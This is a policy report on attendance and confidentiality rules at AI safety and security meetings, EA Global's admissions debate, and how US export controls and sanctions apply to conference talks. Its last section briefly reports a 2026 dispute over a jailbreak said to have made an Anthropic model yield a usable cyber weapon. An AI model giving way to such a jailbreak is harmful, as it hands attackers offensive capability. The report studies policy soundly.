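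AI Security Forum's rules address sensitive information only as something to handle after admission. Unless a session had its own rule, the forum allowed participants to use what they heard but asked them to "exercise discretion in sharing sensitive details". Moderators or organisers were to announce each session's rule at the start, and speakers could opt out of recording. Anyone who broke the policy risked exclusion from future events. Under the forum's *Code of Conduct*, attendees also agreed to respect one another's confidentiality.

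Unlike the Chatham House Rule, the request for discretion covers what people say. But the organisers did not define "sensitive", and participants who were unsure were supposed to ask the organisers. Someone who is wrongly confident that a detail is harmless won't ask, so the unilateralist's curse can still occur under this policy. Speakers could reduce that risk by saying which details must not be shared outside the gathering.

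The forum's Washington event in June 2026 had an even more obvious connection to national security. DC AI Security Forum (2026) listed the National Security Agency, OpenAI and Anthropic among past participants. About 150 people attended in 2025, when, according to AI Security Forum, workshops covered the protection of model weights and AI hardware. For 2026 the organisers again called the event invite-only, took applications and said space was limited. They particularly wanted people in fields such as cybersecurity, defence and biosecurity, but published no requirement for an identity or background check. The event page links to the forum's 2024 sharing policy, so the same request for discretion may have applied.

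### Government meetings without a clearance requirement

Governments may select attendees in much the same way as private organisers do, although they have more power to vet people. In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, held a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks near San Francisco with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In these frameworks, companies define what level of risk from their most advanced AI would be intolerable and how they will stay below it. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

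The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) announced an invite-only event for about 100 people without explaining how the organisers would choose them. Someone requested the criteria under the Freedom of Information Act, complained that the first answer only described the researchers, and asked again. The second answer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024), gives the criteria.

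The conference was mainly for signatories to the Seoul commitments. Other researchers had to have done, or be doing, high-quality work on its topics, and the organisers looked for hands-on experience across all invitees. They would consider expressions of interest, but capacity was limited to 90. The department also named more than 40 organisations, including Stanford University, the AI Now Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It calls their researchers "signatories", apparently by mistake, since companies made the commitments. The criteria include no nationality rule, clearance requirement or background check.

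Some topics in the call for submissions were sensitive, such as the risk of model weights being stolen and what companies should disclose only to governments or selected groups. But the institute published the call and intended to publish most of the submissions. Closing the event would then mainly have kept the discussion private, along with any submissions the organisers chose not to publish.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British public-private partnership, held a smaller closed meeting with Microsoft in San Francisco. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was to chair it. The laboratory's *Advancing Public‑Private Collaboration in Agentic AI Security* advertised a roundtable for up to 20 senior people from companies, universities, standards bodies and the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New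 Zealand). The hosts had to approve each registration, and the address was visible only after registering.

The hosts gave limited space as their only reason, which isn't entirely convincing. The event's registration site lists 46 people as having attended. That count may include people who registered but didn't come, but if it is right, the room held more than twice the advertised number.

### Events with classified sessions

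MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, runs a workshop on Recent Advances in AI for National Security (RAAINS). The laboratory's *Required Security Clearance Form* for March 2026 gives the overall classification as Top Secret/SCI. SCI, or sensitive compartmented information, is intelligence material that requires special approval on top of a clearance. Anyone reading only the form could conclude that the whole workshop required a clearance.

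It did not. Under MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Security* rules, US citizens and permanent residents could attend without one, except for a single session on trustworthy and assured AI. The laboratory's *About the Workshop* is slightly stricter and admits permanent residents to only some sessions.

For the clearance check, attendees gave their Social Security number, date and place of birth, and citizenship, and their employer's security officer certified their clearance level. A valid clearance was not enough, because the laboratory follows the US Defense Department's position that the organisation disclosing classified information decides whether a recipient needs to know it. None of the other events' published rules comes as close to deciding which content each person may see.

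MIT Lincoln Laboratory checked everyone's identity every day. Attendees had to keep phones and bags out of the auditorium and leave laptops, cameras and fitness trackers in the car or hotel room. The laboratory says these rules covered the unclassified sessions too because it is a secure facility. So some rules that look like precautions about AI research are security rules of the venue. For the 2025 workshop, the laboratory accepted only unclassified material through its public submission system and asked anyone with a classified or otherwise controlled talk to make separate arrangements.

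The *AI Workshop* held in April 2026 by the Military Operations Research Society (MORS), a professional body for defence analysts, had three unclassified days and a fourth at the Secret level. Citizens of the Five Eyes countries could register, and MORS could admit citizens of other US allies at its discretion. The two days of unclassified talks were at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Secret day was at RAND, a research organisation that does defence work. Researchers have proposed a similar divided format for hazardous AI information.

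MORS's unclassified programme had a track on targeting, including the use of AI to match weapons to targets. The secret day covered intelligence and special operations, cyber and electronic warfare, and threats to military AI systems. Presumably a talk's classification depends on its detail, not on how dangerous its title sounds. MORS also required security approval for papers in its published proceedings, so it controlled content as well as entry.

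### The rules side by side

The table compares twelve gatherings. "Not stated" means the organisers' announcements and terms described above contain no such rule. Bold type marks a missing reason.

| Gathering | How one gets in | Who decides | What is checked | What may be repeated | Penalty for breach | Reason for limiting entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | One place per paper; public sale; waiting list | Order of registration, then a weighted draw | Authorship, for reserved places | Not stated | Not stated | Capacity; fair access |
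| ICML 2026 | Public sale up to a cap; reserved places | Order of registration | Authorship or sponsorship, for reserved places | Not stated | Not stated | Venue limits; quality of exchange |
| ICLR 2026 | Public sale | Nobody selects | Student ID, for the discount | Not stated | Not stated | **None published** |
| AISUM25 | Application | Organisers | Short application form | Not stated | Not stated | Space; mix of people |
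| *London Alignment Workshop* 2026 | Invitation; anyone may express interest | FAR.AI | Background and interests | Off the record by default | Removal; future restrictions | **None published** |
| IASEAI 2025, as listed by Civic Tech Field Guide | Invitation after a statement or proposal | Organisers | The statement or proposal | Not stated | Not stated | **None in the listing** |
| AI Security Forum 2024 | Application, then invitation | Organisers | Not stated | Discretion on sensitive details; session rules; no press quotation | Exclusion from future events | Capacity |
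| DC AI Security Forum 2026 | Application, then invitation | Organisers | Not stated | Not stated separately; links to the 2024 policy | Not stated separately | Limited space |
| Safety frameworks conference 2024, AI Security Institute | Invitation; expressions of interest | Organisers | Relevant work and experience | Not stated; most submissions meant for publication | Not stated | Mainly for signatories; capacity of 90 |
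| Agentic AI roundtable, Laboratory for AI Security Research | Invitation and approved registration | Hosts | Not stated | Not stated, beyond "closed-door" | Not stated | Limited space |
| RAAINS 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Registration; clearance for one session | Laboratory; security officers certify clearances | Daily ID; citizenship or residence; clearance | No photographs or recording | Not stated | Classified session; **none for citizenship** |
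| MORS 2026 | Registration; clearance for the last day | MORS | Citizenship; clearance | Not stated; papers need security approval | Not stated | Classified day; **none for citizenship** |

### Counting the reasons

Seven of the twelve organisers cite limited space, by far the most common reason given for attendance rules: NeurIPS, ICML, the Melbourne unconference, both AI Security Forum events, the UK conference and the roundtable. ICML and the unconference also cite better discussion, and NeurIPS also cites fair access. The table shows no published reason for three of the twelve, although ICLR has little need to give one because anyone can buy a place.

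RAAINS and MORS limit one session or one day to people with clearances because the material is classified. Neither explains why it restricts the unclassified parts by nationality. Gatherings can also exclude people for legal reasons. In 2026 NeurIPS apologised for linking its handbook to a US sanctions tool that was broader than its legal obligations, though that dispute was over who could submit papers.

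Only three of the twelve sets of rules mention dangerous or sensitive information. RAAINS and MORS restrict who may enter because of it, and RAAINS also bans recording. The 2024 AI Security Forum limited what attendees could repeat. The Washington forum would be a fourth if the 2024 policy applied there. None of the twelve uses the terms "dual-use" or "information hazard" in its admission rules, and only the two events with classified sessions cite the content as a reason to exclude anyone.

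The count depends on a narrow reading of information hazards. Bostrom's broad definition would also include the London workshop's off-the-record policy. US export law generally exempts information that people are free to pass on, so limits on what attendees may repeat can also have legal effects. An organiser therefore can't assume that a confidentiality rule is a harmless precaution.

These twelve events cover several types but are not a random sample, so seven in twelve is not an estimate for the whole field. A sample with more military workshops would include more clearance rules, and one with more academic conferences would include more attendance caps and waiting lists.

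### How far published rules show actual decisions

"Limited space" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers choose the space. An organiser who wants a confidential conversation can book a small room and truthfully tell applicants that it is full, and one who can't afford a bigger hall will give the same explanation. It would help to know whether an event turned people away while it had empty seats. NeurIPS instead put unused places back on sale, but the published rules of the smaller events don't show whether this happened there.

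The rules are most reliable as a guide to who can attend large conferences, where buying a ticket secures admission and nobody assesses the buyer. They are much less informative about events where organisers choose individuals. The UK criteria, for example, leave plenty of room for judgement about what counts as high-quality work, and they became public only because somebody persisted. FAR.AI warns people who express interest that they may not hear back, and those who don't won't know whether they lacked relevant experience, applied in a crowded year or were seen as a risk.

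Organisers who vet people for security may also have good reason to keep the checks secret, since publishing them would help a hostile applicant prepare. The lack of a background check in the AI Security Forum's public rules is therefore only weak evidence that nobody does one. Better evidence would be a record of who applied, whom the organisers refused and what they wrote about each case at the time. Few outsiders see such records, although arguments over admission to EA Global, a conference series for the effective altruism movement, have made some organisers' reasoning public.

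## Organisers' figures and surveys: the dispute over EA Global

EA Global serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences, has published how many people apply, how many it accepts and the cost per attendee. Its staff have also publicly defended their admissions policy against people who wanted them to admit everyone.

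*10 years of EA Global* counts 24 conferences since 2015, with more than 18,000 attendees. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that 2,943 different people attended at least one in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also supports EAGx conferences, which local organisers run with a lower bar for admission.

The EA Global programme covers AI safety, global health, animal welfare, pandemic prevention and other causes. The Centre sets no target for how many attendees work on each.

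AI is probably a large part of the programme, although the Centre's figures combine it with other risks. The Centre wrote in *Moderation and Content* that roughly half of its introductory material on specific causes covers existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), especially from AI and pandemics. It added that EA Global talks tend to give existential risk slightly less weight. Organisers of a conference in Boston told an applicant quoted in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that they expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health.

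### How the Centre judges an application

One member of the admissions team reads each application, and one or two others read the borderline ones. They may look up the applicant online and on LinkedIn, and they sometimes contact references.

The reviewers mainly consider whether applicants understand the core ideas of effective altruism and whether they are in a position to do useful work based on those ideas, or to help others do it. Applicants may be rejected if they write only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience, or if they mainly want to meet like-minded people.

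Somebody who has spent 15 years governing nonprofits might get in despite being new to effective altruism. Since 2024, the Centre has given less weight to knowledge of the movement when an applicant has a lot of work experience. Applicants may also disagree with the movement's priorities if they explain why.

In *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, the Centre conceded that many of these judgements are subjective, that reasonable people could disagree about them, and that it had made mistakes both for and against applicants. It gives little individual feedback because it receives thousands of applications and often has nothing constructive to suggest.

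### Approval rates and costs

The table gives the Centre's approval rates, with the number of refusals calculated from them.

| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 67.69% | 457 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 91.91% | 143 |
| 2022 | Washington, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 75.95% | 1,440 |
| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76.16% | 962 |
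| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84.45% | 538 |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because the Centre also invited people to attend online. About 900 people came to London that year and another 630 joined virtually. Online guests don't need space or food at the venue, but they also get less out of the event. They reported fewer than three new connections each, compared with about ten for people who attended in person.

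Excluding 2021, the approval rate rose from 68% to 84%, but the admission standard may not have fallen by that much. The number of applicants dropped by 42% between 2022 and 2024, and if weaker candidates stopped applying, the rate would have risen even if the standard hadn't changed. The Centre suspects that its more generous treatment of experienced professionals explains part of the increase.

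The 2024 approval rate appears to be the latest published. Li and colleagues report that the number of unique attendees grew by 28% in 2025 with no change to the admissions bar. They attribute the growth to a move from Boston to New York and more email outreach, but give no approval rate. The 2026 call for applications, *EA Global 2026*, still refers applicants to the Centre's earlier account of its admissions bar for past rates.

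*Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* reports that the Centre's average cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, partly because the Centre served fewer meals and negotiated cheaper venues. After ticket sales and donations from attendees, the net cost fell from $1,900 to $1,300. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports a net cost of about $850 per attendee for the London conference of June 2025.

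At the 2024 average cost per attendee, admitting everyone the Centre refused that year would have cost about $700,000. The real figure would probably have been lower, since some would not have come and extra guests add little to fixed costs unless they require a bigger venue.

Cost also keeps people out. The default ticket is $500, although the Centre offers cheaper and free ones. An organiser reported that 216 people cancelled in 2024 because they could not afford to attend. The Centre also turned down travel support requests from 360 people who then did not come to the Bay Area or London conferences, though some may have had other reasons. The two groups may overlap, but cost could have excluded about as many people as the admissions team did.

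### Alexander's case for open admission

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Open EA Global* (2022) that the conference should admit anyone who wanted to come. He regarded its small size as a choice, because the previous one had drawn 1,500 people while NeurIPS had drawn 13,000. Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied in the comments.

Alexander doubted that anyone can reliably identify promising people. In his early twenties he taught beginners' English for a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt, while the journalist Kelsey Piper was on leave from college and babysitting a friend's child in return for room and board. In 2020 they gave a talk together to ambitious students who expected career advice. Nathan agreed that promise is hard to judge but thought an application gives some indication of it. Neither Alexander nor Nathan had data, but the Centre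 could collect some by following applicants just above and just below the bar for several years, though any difference between the two groups might come from attending the conference.

Good people may also decide not to apply. Alexander had stayed away because he did not want to take a place from an eager student, and two others in a group of five told him they had stopped applying for similar reasons. Nathan explained that they would not have taken anyone's place, because the Centre admitted everyone above the bar. But the Centre had given people good reason to believe otherwise. A commenter quoted their acceptance email, which asked people who couldn't come to let the Centre give their spot to another applicant. Nathan said the template was out of date and changed it.

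Alexander also worried that organisers would choose people who fitted their current idea of useful work, even though the movement is supposed to be looking for causes it has missed. The conversation he remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce the social pressure to drink. Nathan did not answer this worry directly, but said that the Centre revised its process every year. The criteria it later published allow thoughtful dissent, but applicants have to express it in a way that reviewers won't mistake for ignorance, which is easier for people who already know how the movement talks.

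The argument that rejection drives people away began with an anonymous comment. Its writer, a physician, later told the whole story in *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions*. They had followed effective altruism since 2010 and had chosen medicine partly to earn money to donate. The Centre refused them three times. They spent two hours on the third application and had a well-connected friend recommend them, but the Centre would not explain its decision. The physician felt pushed out of the movement. Yet between the first and third refusals they had joined its New York group, at the suggestion of a sympathetic member of the Centre's staff. The case shows how much a refusal can hurt, although this applicant did not leave the movement.

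Alexander estimated the loss using figures he admitted were made up. If the Centre refused 1,000 people a year, 5% of them might quit in anger or discouragement, and another 5% who would have stayed if they had attended might drift away. The movement would then lose 100 people a year. Applying the same invented percentages to the actual refusals gives a loss of 144 people in 2022 and 54 in 2024.

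Nathan replied that the Centre had studied this and believed the discouragement was real but relatively small. An internal report had made the Centre more worried about people who never apply. He gave no figures, so readers could not tell whether by "small" he meant 1% of refused applicants or Alexander's 10%. He also said that EA Global exists to make the world better, and that this sometimes means disappointing members of the movement.

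Alexander suggested opening the conference while restricting its networking app to the most promising people, or running separate selective conferences on AI and global health. Nathan expected a two-tier app to make people feel more like second-class citizens. He liked the idea of specialist conferences, but the Centre lacked the capacity to run them.

### Whether more people would spoil the networking

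Nathan defended selection mainly on the grounds that attendees consistently rate one-to-one conversations as the most valuable part of the event. He thought newcomers would gain less from these conversations and would often do better to learn the basics first. He also feared that the people everyone wants to meet, who can offer jobs and mentoring, would be less keen to attend an unselective event. He said some had complained about this, but rarely in public because it sounds elitist.

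Alexander did not see how extra guests would hurt existing attendees. An expert on plant-based meat at EA Global is already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and economists, and has to plan meetings carefully to find the right people. He doubted that doubling or tripling the crowd would make much difference.

The Centre had asked attendees of the 2022 San Francisco conference about its size. Of those who answered, 34% wanted more people, 53% wanted the same number and 14% wanted fewer. Nathan pointed out that the survey was biased because it only reached people who had been admitted. The Centre refused 24% of applicants in 2022. If all of them had wanted a larger conference, and the survey was accurate for everyone else, support for growth among all applicants could have been roughly 50%. This estimate still leaves out people who never applied. The question was also about size,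 and someone might accept a larger conference with the same admission bar but object to an open one.

Later results partly support Alexander on size. The 2025 London conference had 1,596 attendees, 12% more than the year before, and received the highest recommendation score in the series, 9.07 out of 10. About a third of attendees answered the survey. But the Centre had kept its admissions bar, so the results only help show whether admitting more people of the same kind would spoil the event.

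The EAGx conferences are a better test of a lower bar. In 2024 they scored an average of 8.9, against about 8.8 for EA Global. EAGx attendees reported about nine new connections each, and EA Global attendees reported 27,000 in total, or a little over nine each. If less selective admission ruined networking, the EAGx results should have been worse. The comparison is imperfect because EAGx events are smaller and newcomers may be easier to please. Nathan was also most concerned about senior people, and an average could hide their dissatisfaction. Separate scores for senior attendees at both kinds of event would test his claim more directly.

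### Keeping a bar when 84% get in

When the Centre published its 2024 approval rate, a reader asked why it did not admit everyone except extremely poor fits. The reader argued that most applicants were getting in anyway, and that the appearance of a high bar was putting good people off. The reader granted that an open event might attract much weaker applicants, but did not expect large numbers of unqualified people to overwhelm it.

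The Centre answered that the 16% of applicants who were refused are a poor guide to who would come if there were no bar, because many unsuitable people don't apply now, expecting to be refused. It was unsure that enough good people who are now deterred would come to make up for them. It also feared that, over several years, people would mingle less and senior professionals would lose interest.

That is a reasonable answer, but how much it matters depends on how many more people below the Centre's bar would apply if admission were open, which nobody knows. If the Centre had admitted everyone who applied in 2024, people below its bar would have made up 16% of those accepted. If open admission had tripled their number and attracted nobody else, they would have made up 36%. A single trial event with open admission would give a much better estimate than further argument, although it might miss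 the slow decline.

Several readers had thought the approval rate was much lower. One applicant described spending three hours or more on an application, and another person was shocked that anyone would spend over an hour answering three short questions. The Centre suspects that many people who would clearly qualify do not apply. The approval rate excludes them, so EA Global could accept nearly everyone who applies and still miss many of the people it wants.

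### Networking, money and conduct

The Centre has said that its admissions process helps it reach its target audience, improve networking, spend money well and keep out people who have caused problems or seem likely to. On its current page for applicants, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, it says the conferences are selective to create "a curated networking experience". None of these reasons is about the risk that attendees might misuse what they learn.

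Li and colleagues come closest to giving a security reason when they say that growth could bring more risk from "bad actors". They do not define the term, which could include spies, but the Centre's published rules suggest more ordinary misconduct. The code of conduct in *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* prohibits sexual harassment, disruptive or discriminatory behaviour, and using the event app to arrange romantic meetings, but does not mention sensitive information.

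The Centre also posts recordings of talks online, so dangerous information is more likely to be shared in private conversations than on stage. The London organisers estimated that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place over the 2025 conference weekend, and some attendees at these conferences work at AI companies.

The admissions criteria would do little to keep out someone looking for such information. A capable person with bad intentions could learn the movement's ideas from its website and describe a convincing career plan. The Centre withholds some details of its criteria because applicants might tailor their answers. Its checks could expose an invented job, but a hostile applicant with a real one would probably pass.

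The approval rates also don't show how many dangerous people the Centre has turned away. The 538 refusals in 2024 lump together weak applicants, people looking for a social weekend and anyone with a record of bad behaviour. A breakdown by reason would at least show how often conduct or security was a factor.

Almost all of the Centre's evidence on outcomes is about benefits. The Centre surveys attendees three to four months after each conference, and about 5–10% reply. One law professor met a state legislator at the 2024 Bay Area event, and the two began working on a bill about AI liability. Another attendee found a research fellowship in AI safety. These are good examples of what a refused applicant might miss, but someone who misused what they heard at the conference would be unlikely to report it in the survey.

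## What US law requires: open meetings, export controls and sanctions

How organisers run a meeting can affect whether a speaker needs a government licence under US export law, although the law does not specify whom to admit. A speaker generally needs no licence to present unclassified technology at an open conference, but may need one to present the same material to a small, confidential group.

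### Exporting technology by talking

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of most civilian goods, software and technology, and of some military items. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a person can export it in an email, on a slide or in conversation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* describes a rule that treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected groups. If controlled technology were released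 to an audience in Boston, the release to a Chinese doctoral student on a visa would be a deemed export to China, but the release to a Chinese colleague with a green card would not be a deemed export. The release to someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would be a deemed export to Canada.

Under US export controls, admitting a foreign researcher to a meeting is not itself an export, but what people tell them there may be. Spoken exchanges count, presumably including informal conversations during breaks. In the preamble to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a release has to reveal technology, and that theoretical access does not. The bureau's guidance on biology adds that a foreign researcher can enter a high-containment laboratory without a licence.

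Even a release may need no licence, because the requirement depends on the technology and the listener's country. Technology that is subject to the regulations but not described on the government's control list falls into a residual category, EAR99, and usually needs no licence. Most AI models seem to be in this category. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Biden administration rule would have added an entry for model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

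A talk on training a language model is therefore less likely to need a licence than a talk on making the chips used to train it, so export law is more relevant to AI hardware workshops, such as those at the AI Security Forum in Washington, than to most AI safety meetings.

### When a conference counts as open

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts unclassified technology and software from the export rules once they are "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on passing them on. This covers material posted on a public website, placed in a public library, or distributed without limit at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public". Authors may also send a draft to the organisers of an open conference if they intend it to become public on acceptance. The exemption does not cover some encryption software and certain files for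 making firearms on computer-controlled machines.

If the organiser closes the conference, a speaker can no longer rely on presenting material there to make it count as published. This makes no difference to a paper that is already online, because it is already published. But it could matter a great deal for a company's confidential method of making AI chips, for example. Even sending the slides to a foreign organiser beforehand may then need a licence.

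The Bureau of Industry and Security has read "generally accessible" broadly enough to include some events by invitation. In questions and answers printed in the 2011 edition of the regulations, it considered a prestigious international conference on a subject that required a licence for every country except Canada. Scientists could apply to attend, and the organisers invited those they judged to be the leading researchers. Attendees, some of them foreign, could take notes but not make recordings.

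The bureau answered that the conference was open, so the speaker needed no licence. It would not have been open if the organisers had banned attendees from making any personal record, including notes. The organisers could charge a fee as long as it was reasonably related to their costs and they intended all interested, technically qualified people to be able to attend. Holding the conference in another country made no difference.

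The exemption gives speakers a strange incentive to disclose controlled technology widely, because telling everybody at once frees it from the export rules, while telling only ten carefully chosen foreign colleagues may break them. Under the earlier model of marginal risk, the exemption makes sense for information that people can already get elsewhere, because one more listener adds little risk. It makes less sense for a first disclosure, when nobody in the audience could have learned the material any other way.

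When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions, one public commenter called publication by posting on the internet a "loophole", and another warned of intentional abuse. The bureau nonetheless confirmed that published technology is exempt from the export rules. But publication does not cancel a speaker's other obligations. A researcher with federal funding could present a paper without violating the export rules and still breach the terms of the grant.

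### Whether the 2011 reading still holds

In 2016 the bureau removed the questions and answers from the regulations because it considered them illustrations. Thirty commenters objected. Some argued that answers on a website would carry less weight and that the bureau could change them without the usual rulemaking. The bureau replied that none of the thirty had identified a substantive provision missing from the new text, and it promised to put all the old content on its website. It also said the new definition of "published" kept the same scope.

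The bureau kept its promise about conferences. The answers it issued with the rule, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), repeat the example of the invitation-only conference and the warning about notes. They also allow an open conference to limit its numbers, provided the organisers either admit the first people who apply or select attendees for their relevant scientific or technical competence, experience or responsibility.

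This reading probably still holds. The bureau's guidance on biological and chemical research builds on the 2016 answers and refers readers to them, and § 734.7 still contained the wording on conferences in August 2026. But the commenters had a point, because the current regulation does not mention notes, fees or how organisers select attendees. An organiser who relies on those details is relying on guidance, which the bureau can change more easily than the regulation.

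### Four kinds of meeting

The table shows how the official answers apply to four common arrangements. In each case, the speaker presents unclassified technology that is not available elsewhere and that no other exemption covers.

| Arrangement | Is the meeting open? | Do the official answers settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may register for a fee related to costs, and attendees may take notes | Yes | Yes |
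| Attendance is by invitation, but qualified people may apply and organisers select on competence; attendees may take notes | Yes | Yes |
| The same selection and freedom to take notes, but under the Chatham House Rule | Probably | No |
| Organisers ban notes and all other personal records | No | Yes |

Open registration is the simplest case, but a high fee could still be a problem. In its answers, the bureau mentions a company that teaches proprietary courses on making machine tools. The classes might conceivably count as open, but only if the fee related to the cost of holding them rather than the cost of producing the information.

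A lottery like the one NeurIPS uses for its waiting lists fits the answers awkwardly, because it is neither first come, first served nor selection by competence. This is unlikely to cause problems in practice, since a lottery gives every qualified person a chance and NeurIPS publishes its papers anyway.

For invitation-only meetings, the bureau's answer depends on whether qualified people are eligible to attend. AI safety events that are described as invite-only but accept applications may well meet this condition. A private dinner where the host chooses the guests and nobody else can apply probably does not.

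Security vetting creates a similar difficulty. An organiser who turns down a competent applicant because of nationality or suspected motives is no longer selecting only on competence. "Responsibility" might cover some of these refusals, but in context it more naturally means a person's professional duties. Vetting people to protect dangerous information could therefore end the meeting's open status, which made it lawful to present that information to foreigners without a licence.

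The official answers do not mention the Chatham House Rule. The case for treating a meeting held under the rule as open is fairly strong, because attendees may take notes and use everything they hear, and nobody needs to know who described a manufacturing process to carry it out. But § 734.7 requires that the public can get the technology with no restrictions on passing it on, and an official could argue that a ban on attribution is such a restriction. That argument seems weak, but a cautious speaker with controlled technology would want an answer from the bureau before presenting it.

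An off-the-record rule is riskier because it limits what attendees may repeat, even if they may take notes. An American speaker presenting controlled, unpublished technology at FAR.AI's off-the-record workshop in London could not safely assume the meeting counts as open, and holding it abroad would not change that. It is unclear whether the AI Security Forum's request for discretion counts as a restriction.

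The last row of the table can affect people in the same audience very differently. Suppose an engineer at a chip company describes a confidential process that needs a licence for every country except Canada. Her listeners include a Canadian citizen, a German citizen on a visa and an Indian citizen with a green card. If the workshop is open, she needs no licence for any of them. If the organiser bans notes, she needs one for the German but not for the other two. The organiser may have banned notes only to make people feel free to talk, and the engineer may not realise that the ban has changed her legal position.

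Organizers can also avoid deemed exports by admitting no foreign nationals, a category that does not include permanent residents under the rule. This may be why MIT Lincoln Laboratory limits even the unclassified RAAINS sessions to US citizens and permanent residents. It explains the MORS workshop's policy less well, because that workshop admits citizens of allied countries, whom the rule treats as foreign.

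Some talks at such workshops may also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military items. Those rules have their own definition of public information, so the Commerce Department's answers about open conferences do not automatically apply.

### Research that its authors intend to publish

Many speakers at closed meetings don't need the conference exemption because the one for fundamental research covers them. The regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is generally outside the export rules if the researchers intend to publish it. A 1985 Reagan administration directive established the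 concept after Cold War disputes over foreign access to American science.

Research can qualify for the exemption wherever it takes place. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that research at accredited American universities qualifies, but company research can too. A company may review a paper to protect its patents without ending the exemption. If the company can use the review to keep the results secret, the exemption does not apply until it has cleared the researchers to publish. An AI company's employee can therefore discuss an unpublished paper at a closed workshop once her employer has cleared it for publication, provided she intends to publish it.

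In one of the bureau's answers, a university researcher asks whether he needs a licence to tell a visiting Chinese expert about unpublished work on engineered ceramics and composites. The bureau replies that he probably does not, if the work is fundamental research that he intends to publish, but advises him to assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of potential military value. So the bureau did not require a licence even though it expected some information to reach a foreign government. The 2011 version also offered to put worried researchers in touch with government scientists.

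The exemption is awkward for researchers who worry about information hazards. According to the bureau, if an investigator voluntarily leaves a method or result out of a paper because of security concerns, that information becomes subject to the export rules, while the rest of the research stays exempt. Leaving it out does not make earlier exports of it unlawful, but later ones may need a licence.

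The deemed-export rule affects proposals to split a conference into open talks and a small screened session for sensitive details. Suppose a researcher studying AI and biology publishes her general findings but withholds a laboratory method because it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If the method counts as controlled technology, explaining it in the screened session to a foreign researcher who works on defences could be a deemed export, even if he is best placed to develop a countermeasure. The organisers would need to check nationalities as well as trustworthiness, or the speaker would need a licence.

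Delaying publication is legally easier than withholding results permanently. The bureau had proposed requiring that researchers be free to publish without restriction or delay. It dropped the words about delay after a commenter pointed out that authors often publish late for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. The bureau said the key point was the ability to publish without restriction. A university team that briefs defenders in private and publishes its full results a year later can therefore probably keep the exemption, as long as it intends to publish and nobody else can block publication.

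### Sanctions on particular people

Export controls mainly depend on what a speaker reveals, while Treasury sanctions can make any dealings with a person unlawful. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers these sanctions, many under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list) with whom US persons may not deal. An organiser who pays a listed speaker or sells a listed person a ticket may be breaking the law even if every slide is already public.

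Congress limited this power through the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using the Act to control "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review compares this exemption to the one for published technology and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. It describes the sanctions exemption as covering materials that already exist, which makes a finished paper easier to defend than a talk that a sanctioned speaker has yet to write. Because the exemption is for materials, it does not obviously cover the speaker's hotel and flight.

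In 2024 the Treasury reached a settlement over sanctioned speakers at conferences. The settlement has conditions, so organisers cannot treat it as general permission to host sanctioned speakers.

Open registration helps a speaker under the export rules, but it also makes it easier for someone on the SDN sanctions list to buy a ticket unnoticed. Organisers can check names against that list without screening everyone else by nationality. They can also screen too broadly, as NeurIPS did in 2026 with the sanctions tool in its handbook.

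### The June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a more limited group. On 12 June, soon after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to deny both models to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

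Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company restored access the next day.

The dispute was over a jailbreak. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government's stated worry was that foreigners could use the models to do harm, which is closer to an information hazard than the reasons given for most admission rules at AI meetings.

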